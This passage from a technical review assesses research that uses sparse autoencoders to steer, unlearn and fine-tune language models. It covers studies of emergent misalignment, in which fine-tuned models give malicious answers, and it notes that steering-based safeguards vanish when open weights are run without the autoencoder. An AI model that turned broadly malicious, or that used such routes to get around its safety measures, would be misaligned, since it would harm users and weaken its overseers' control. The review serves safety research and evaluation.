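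The steering formula suggests why this is hard to avoid. Clamping a refusal latent to a high value adds nearly the same vector to every token, whether the request is harmful or harmless. One could apply the edit only when a detector finds harmful intent, but Smith and colleagues found that a linear probe detects it better than an SAE. Once the probe has flagged a harmful request, the system can also decline it without steering.

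SAEs are better suited to suppression, since setting a latent to zero changes nothing on tokens where it is already off. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 case study in which Karvonen and others used SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, in its code. No other method they tried controlled the model better without doing more damage to its other abilities. Regular expressions are easy to recognise and rare in most text, so a latent for them can stay off nearly all the time.

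### Making a model forget

*Unlearning* tries to remove an area of knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. Clamping the relevant latents to zero seems the obvious approach, but there are several ways for the knowledge to survive:

- A latent may fail to fire on some instances of its concept, as happens with absorption, and zeroing it then does nothing there.
- Other latents may carry part of the concept.
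- The reconstruction error may contain part of it too, and the steering procedure puts the error back.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tested the idea on two small Gemma models with questions about hazardous biology. Setting latents to zero was ineffective. They had to clamp them to negative values, which replaces $x$ with

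$$x - (z_i + c)\,d_i$$

for some positive $c$. The model then receives an activation that points away from the concept, instead of one that merely lacks the latent's contribution. A single latent could make a model fail some of the questions with few side effects outside biology. Removing more of the knowledge took several latents at once, and the side effects were then as large as those of an existing fine-tuning method, or larger.

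Later work has not produced a clear success on this task, and poor results on removing knowledge were one reason Smith and colleagues moved away from SAE research. Fereidouni and colleagues did better with a label-based edit that weakens latents instead of reversing them, but they tested it on classifying ordinary subjects such as news topics, not on resisting attempts to extract dangerous knowledge.

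Even a perfect edit of this kind would only hide the knowledge, because the model's weights stay the same. Anyone who can run the model without the SAE gets the original behaviour back. This makes steering a poor safeguard for models whose weights are public, although it could still work for a company that runs the model on its own servers.

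## Do sparse autoencoders help when a model is adapted by training?

An SAE learns to reproduce a model's existing activations, but fine-tuning changes what the model computes. An SAE trained before fine-tuning can describe the change with few features only if fine-tuning mostly strengthens or weakens concepts the model already had.

A dictionary of 16,384 decoder vectors normally spans all 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations, so some combination of latents can reproduce any change. But if fine-tuning introduces a direction unrelated to the dictionary, the closest decoder vector will typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.08 with it, which accounts for 0.7% of its squared length. Accounting for even half of the squared length would take around 100 latents, and their descriptions would not help explain the new concept.

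Researchers have nevertheless built SAEs into training in several ways. Few of these studies compare the SAE's features with something equally restrictive but less meaningful, such as random directions or the principal components of the activations. Without that comparison, one can't tell whether the features are responsible for a gain.

### Starting LoRA from safety latents

If $BA$ is the product that LoRA adds to a weight matrix, the change in the layer's output is always a combination of the $r$ columns of $B$. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, use an SAE to choose them. Their method, SAILS, trains a model to refuse harmful requests:

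1. Run the SAE on safe and unsafe responses and select the latents whose average activity differs most between the two.
2. Take those latents' decoder vectors and compute their principal components.
3. Turn the leading components into 16 perpendicular unit vectors, multiply them by 0.1 and use them as the initial columns of $B$.
4. Train $A$ and $B$ on conversations in which an assistant behaved safely.

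The SAE therefore determines only where training starts. By the end, the columns of $B$ had turned away from their initial subspace by an average of 41 to 54 degrees, depending on the model. An optional penalty reduced this to 10 to 13 degrees, but safety was slightly worse with it.

The table gives the share of harmful prompts that received a safe answer, as judged by another language model.

| Method | Weights trained | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
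|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 52.8% | 57.6% | 62.0% |
| Safety prompt | none | 88.0% | 94.2% | 90.6% |
| LoRA | 0.19–0.24% | 87.6% | 92.4% | 92.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 89.2% | 92.2% | 92.8% |
| SAILS | 0.19–0.24% | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Developer's instruction-tuned model | 100% | 94.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% |

SAILS trains as many weights as LoRA, but the improvement in safety is large. It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the SAE, because Wang, Ma and colleagues did not test random directions or principal components of the activations. Ordinary LoRA starts with $B$ at zero, so SAILS changes the size and arrangement of the initial columns as well as their directions. A comparison with sixteen random perpendicular vectors of the same length would separate these effects.

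Two details suggest the directions may matter less than the method's name implies. At layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, the SAE's latents barely distinguished safe from unsafe responses, yet SAILS applied to that layer alone reached 95.4%, well above LoRA. The published settings also select the top 30% of latents, about 4,900 of 16,384, and the leading principal components of so many decoder vectors may mostly reflect what the whole dictionary has in common.

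The safety rate does not distinguish a clear refusal from a confused answer. For example, the SAILS model responded to a question about how to smuggle drugs with a request for the user's favourite superhero, followed by an apology for not understanding. The study also did not test whether the model had started refusing harmless requests. It did test general ability with multiple-choice questions, and SAILS scored at least as well as LoRA on all three models.

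Wang, Ma and colleagues support SAILS with theorems about recovering a "safety subspace" spanned by $r$ concept directions. They measure the error of an estimate by $\|P_{\text{estimate}} - P_{\text{true}}\|_F$, where each $P$ is the projection onto a subspace. They compare the SAE with difference-in-means, which gives a single direction and so misses the other $r - 1$ dimensions. Its error is always $\sqrt{r-1}$, or 3.9 when $r$ is 16. The error would be the same if every neuron were monosemantic, so it is not evidence that superposition is the obstacle. A fairer comparison would use a method that also estimates $r$ directions.

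For the SAE, the theorem bounds the error by

$$\frac{2\sqrt{r}\,\nu}{\sigma_0 - \sqrt{r}\,\nu},$$

where $\nu$ is the largest distance between a relevant decoder vector and its true direction, and $\sigma_0$ is at most 1 and shrinks as the true directions overlap. With $r = 16$, the bound applies only if $\nu$ is below 0.25, which means a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 for every relevant latent. If two SAEs both met this condition, their matching decoder vectors would have a similarity of at least 0.87. Nelson and colleagues found an average of 0.81 between training runs on Pythia-160M, so real dictionaries may well be too inaccurate for the theorem.

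### Learning which latents to adjust

Instead of changing the model's weights, one can train a small network to steer it. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, call their version feature steering with reinforcement learning. The language model and the SAE both stay frozen. At one layer, an adapter computes $u = W_a x + b_a$ from the activation, with one entry per latent, and then

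$$v_i = \mathrm{sign}(u_i)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(|u_i| - \tau_i\big), \qquad x_{\text{steered}} = x + \sum_i v_i\, d_i.$$

If the threshold $\tau_i$ is 1, a value of 3 strengthens latent $i$ by 2, a value of −3 weakens it by 2, and a value of 0.5 leaves it unchanged. The edit depends on the activation at each token, whereas ordinary steering makes a fixed edit. Despite its name, the method trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. The loss falls as the model assigns more probability per token to the preferred answer than to the rejected one. An L1 penalty keeps the number of adjusted latents low.

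The adapter met its training objective on Gemma-2-9B even better than full fine-tuning did, but it badly damaged the model.

| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | Preference loss | Mathematics problems solved | Win rate in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 75.7% | 34.7% |
| Full fine-tuning on preferences | 2.74 | 77.8% | not reported |
| Latent adapter | 2.46 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
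| Latent adapter without style latents | 2.62 | 18.6% | 5.6% |

Ferrao and colleagues present the method as a way to diagnose preference training, not as a replacement for it. They had a language model use the latents' descriptions to sort them into groups, including "style" (such as punctuation and lists) and "alignment" (such as ethics and honesty). Cancelling the adapter's changes to 1,889 style latents raised the loss from 2.46 to 3.21, while doing the same for 2,920 alignment latents raised it only to 2.67. The difference was much larger on the 2B model, where the loss rose from 2.58 to 5.12 for style and to 2.63 for alignment. They conclude that preference training rewards presentation as a substitute for quality.

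This is a convincing description of the adapter but weaker evidence about ordinary preference training. Full fine-tuning reached a similar loss on the 9B model, and the model kept its ability to do mathematics, so the two methods must have found different solutions. The adapter's reliance on style may therefore come partly from having only one layer and one dictionary to work with. The sorting of latents also agreed only moderately with human labels. The alternatives that Ferrao and colleagues describe, such as a fixed steering vector or a different activation function, all keep the SAE's dictionary. An adapter using a random dictionary would show whether the learned directions help lower the loss, though its latents would have no descriptions to analyse.

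A fixed dictionary makes adapters easy to compare, but Ferrao and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot reveal concepts that emerge during training. *DSPA* (2026) trains no adapter and instead uses preference data to determine which latents to adjust in the response, given the latents active in the prompt.

### Stopping a concept from growing

An SAE can also help prevent a model from learning unwanted behavior during fine-tuning. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on insecure code began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. Fine-tuning on bad medical or financial advice has a similar effect. Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning the same year. It deletes the directions of unwanted concepts, which an SAE can help identify, from the activations while the model trains, so that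 training cannot use them.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalise unwanted latents instead of deleting them. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice to produce a misaligned model. With an SAE at layer 20, they found the latents whose activity had changed most, and kept those that could make the original model misaligned and also repair the misaligned one. Then they fine-tuned the original model again with an additional loss,

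$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \in K^+} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_k^{\text{base}} - z_k\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $K^+$ contains latents that increase with misalignment, $K^-$ contains those that decrease, and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is the latent's value in a frozen copy of the original model. A latent in $K^+$ adds 0.25 to the sum if it rises from 1.0 to 1.5, but nothing if it falls to 0.5.

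The same latents worked for six kinds of bad advice and insecure code. On average, misalignment on unrelated questions fell by 93%, incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4%. The test was demanding because the model had to learn to give bad advice in one domain without becoming malicious elsewhere. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also report a better trade-off than several other methods achieved, including steering and a penalty on any change in the model's predictions.

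With longer fine-tuning, however, the misalignment came back. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that the model had begun to use other features or layers. Penalising a short list of latents does not stop the model from using the rest of the space, and the dictionary may contain close substitutes for the penalised latents. The method also requires someone to produce the misaligned model first, so it can prevent only a failure that is already known.

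A related experiment suggests that the SAE is not essential. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same responses twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The two sets of activations differed mainly within a small subspace, much of which was the same in medicine, finance, sport and code. Projecting out this subspace during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while projecting out a random subspace of the same size had no effect.

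Most of the SAE studies lack this random control, and directions found by simple contrasts passed it. But the projection also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, whereas BLOCK-EM largely preserved that behaviour. The two studies used different models and questions, so their rates of misalignment aren't comparable.

### Training around a frozen SAE

Most researchers have tried to reduce the extra prediction loss from SAE reconstructions by improving the SAE. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead adapted the model. They inserted a frozen SAE after one layer and trained LoRA adapters to make the model's predictions with the SAE match its original predictions:

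$$\min_{A,\,B}\ \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y},\, y).$$

With Gemma Scope SAEs, 15 million tokens of training removed 30% to 55% of the extra prediction loss. The method worked on models of up to 27 billion parameters. An adapter on only the next layer achieved 88% of the improvement from adapting all the later layers. But predictions got worse on 37% of tokens.

The benefit was greater when several SAEs were used at once, as when researchers trace a computation through the model. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, adaptation reduced the loss from 7.83 to 2.78. Steering with four selected latents also became slightly more effective.

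The drawback is that the explanation now applies to a modified model. Karvonen later found that briefly fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than adapting the whole model, and clearly better than adapting only the layers after the SAE. So with a single SAE, there is little reason to change the model, at least when the aim is to understand it.

In *Resa*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) make a much more surprising claim about nearly the same procedure. They start with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to reason step by step. They train an SAE on one layer's activations, using questions and final answers without the reasoning between them. They then insert the frozen SAE, train LoRA adapters with the KL loss above, and remove the SAE. The whole process takes about 20 minutes and costs about a dollar.

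The average score on six mathematics and science tests rose from 41.2% to 48.1%. A version of the model trained by reinforcement learning on the same questions scored 48.2%. Wang, Asilis and colleagues conclude that the SAE captures reasoning features and that training builds them into the model.

The loss gives little reason to expect this, because it rewards the adapters for undoing the damage done by the SAE, not for answering correctly. When Chen, Engels and Tegmark removed the SAE after their version of the training, general ability hardly changed. Gemma-2-2B's score on a broad knowledge test went from 49.3% to 50.0%, and Gemma-2-9B's from 70.0% to 68.8%.

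The evidence that reasoning features are responsible is also weak. Wang, Asilis and colleagues counted latents that fired only on the markers at the start and end of the model's reasoning, and repeated the procedure at 26 layers. The best result, 49.4%, came from a layer with no such latents, while the layer with the most scored 47.7%. They argue that the scores and the latents are distributed similarly across layers, because the scores fit three clusters centred near layers 5.6, 15.1 and 23.0, close to the centres for the latents. But if all 26 layers had scored the same, dividing them into three equal blocks would have given similar centres, at about 5.8, 14.5 and 23.2.

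Chance could account for most of the differences between layers. Two of the six tests have 30 questions each and a third has 40, so the standard error of an average score is about 2.4 points, larger than the standard deviation of the 26 scores, which was about 1.0. All 26 were well above the original model's score, so the gain itself is less likely to be chance, unless that one baseline measurement was unusually low.

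The SAE's importance is meant to be shown by a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, which scored 39.0%. This fine-tuning taught a reasoning model to give the answer where its reasoning should be, so a poor result was likely with or without an SAE. An informative test would keep the KL loss but replace the trained SAE with an untrained one or with a projection onto principal components. Wang, Asilis and colleagues mainly compare different ways of training the SAE. If an untrained SAE gave the same gain, the method could still be useful, but the gain wouldn't be evidence about reasoning features.

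### Comparing a model before and after

SAEs have a stronger record when they only measure what training did. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied why narrow fine-tuning made OpenAI's GPT-4o broadly malicious. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the model's activations over pretraining text, and then applied it before and after fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice. The comparison, known as *model diffing*, had four steps:

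1. Run both models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and rank the latents by how much their average activity increased.
2. Steer the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents.
3. Keep the ten that caused the most misalignment without making the model incoherent, and check that steering the misaligned models the other way suppressed it.
4. Interpret those ten from the texts that activate them most strongly.

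The strongest latent, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", fired on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others concerned sarcasm or satirical bad advice. These results suggest why training on a narrow set of bad examples changes a model's behavior more broadly. Strengthening a persona learned in pretraining makes the model more likely to produce the bad examples, but it also affects the model's other answers.

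The toxic persona latent also gave an early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although the models still scored zero for misalignment. Misalignment appeared only when 25% of the health advice examples, or 75% of the code examples, were bad. The latent separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had used nine of the same misaligned models to rank the latents.

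They could also find the relevant latents without prompts designed to reveal misalignment. Using only the fine-tuning data, they found the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents among the 100 latents whose activity rose most. An auditor could read 100 descriptions, but would recognise the important ones more easily if they already knew what went wrong.

Some latents become more active after fine-tuning simply because the model has learned more about a subject. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares the fine-tuned model with a second model fine-tuned on harmless data from the same domain, so that changes due to the subject largely cancel out.

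Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found SAEs quicker than simpler methods of analysing activations. They acknowledge that this was an easy case, because the behaviour was conspicuous, they already knew about it, and the fine-tuning was brief. Most importantly for the SAE, the persona was in the pretraining data, so the old dictionary had a latent for it.

### Does the old dictionary still fit?

By contrast, Prasanth K (2026) found in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* that SAEs trained on the original model represented the changes from fine-tuning poorly. He trained four LoRA adapters on Gemma-2-9B with general instruction data, subtracted the original model's activations from the adapted model's, and passed the differences through Gemma Scope SAEs. The reconstruction error was 1.1 to 2.5 times the size of the difference, so an output of zero would have been more accurate. New SAEs trained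 on the differences had errors 46% to 86% lower. He concludes that safety audits using the original SAEs could miss what an adapter adds.

This test cannot support such a strong conclusion. Gemma Scope's SAEs learned to reconstruct whole activations, and their decoders add a learned offset to every output. Even if an adapter only strengthened one existing latent, the SAE could fail to reconstruct the difference between the two models' activations, because that difference does not look like an activation. The errors at layer 5 fit this explanation. Multiplying each relative error by the average size of the difference gives an absolute error of 45 to 48 for all four adapters, roughly what a fixed offset would produce. Encoding the two models' full activations separately and comparing the latents, as OpenAI's researchers did, would be a fairer test.

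Prasanth K also compared the new SAEs' decoder vectors with Gemma Scope's. On average, each vector's closest match had a cosine similarity of 0.071. Each vector had 16,384 candidates, and the best match among that many random directions in 3,584 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.066. Prasanth K describes the result as slightly above the zero expected by chance, but zero is the expected similarity for a single random pair.

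The new decoder vectors were almost unrelated to the old ones. This could mean that the adapters created new features, or that the new SAEs, trained on about a million tokens, had learned very little. Latents that seldom fire would stay near their random starting directions. The adapters were also weak, since the adapted model gave the same answers as the original on test prompts. Prasanth K notes that the study lacks a comparison between two SAEs trained on the original model, which would show how much disagreement to expect without adaptation.

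Other evidence on transfer is mixed. Chen, Engels and Tegmark cite two studies from 2024. In one, Kutsyk and colleagues found that whether an SAE still works after a language model is trained for chat depends on the model. In the other, Kissane and colleagues found a latent for refusal in SAEs trained on chat data, but not in SAEs trained on general text. Similarly, Smith and colleagues' probes for harmful intent improved when the researchers fine-tuned their SAEs on chats.

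Before using an old SAE on a fine-tuned model, one can run both models on the same texts and compare the SAE's explained variance and prediction loss. Much worse results on the fine-tuned model are a clear warning, but the SAE can still fit poorly when the results are only slightly worse. For example, if fine-tuning adds a direction that carries 0.5% of the variance, an SAE that misses it completely loses only half a percentage point of explained variance. It is therefore better to check the reconstruction error on responses where the two models behave differently. For longer training, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues suggest crosscoders, which learn a single dictionary from both models' activations and so can include latents for concepts that only the fine-tuned model has.
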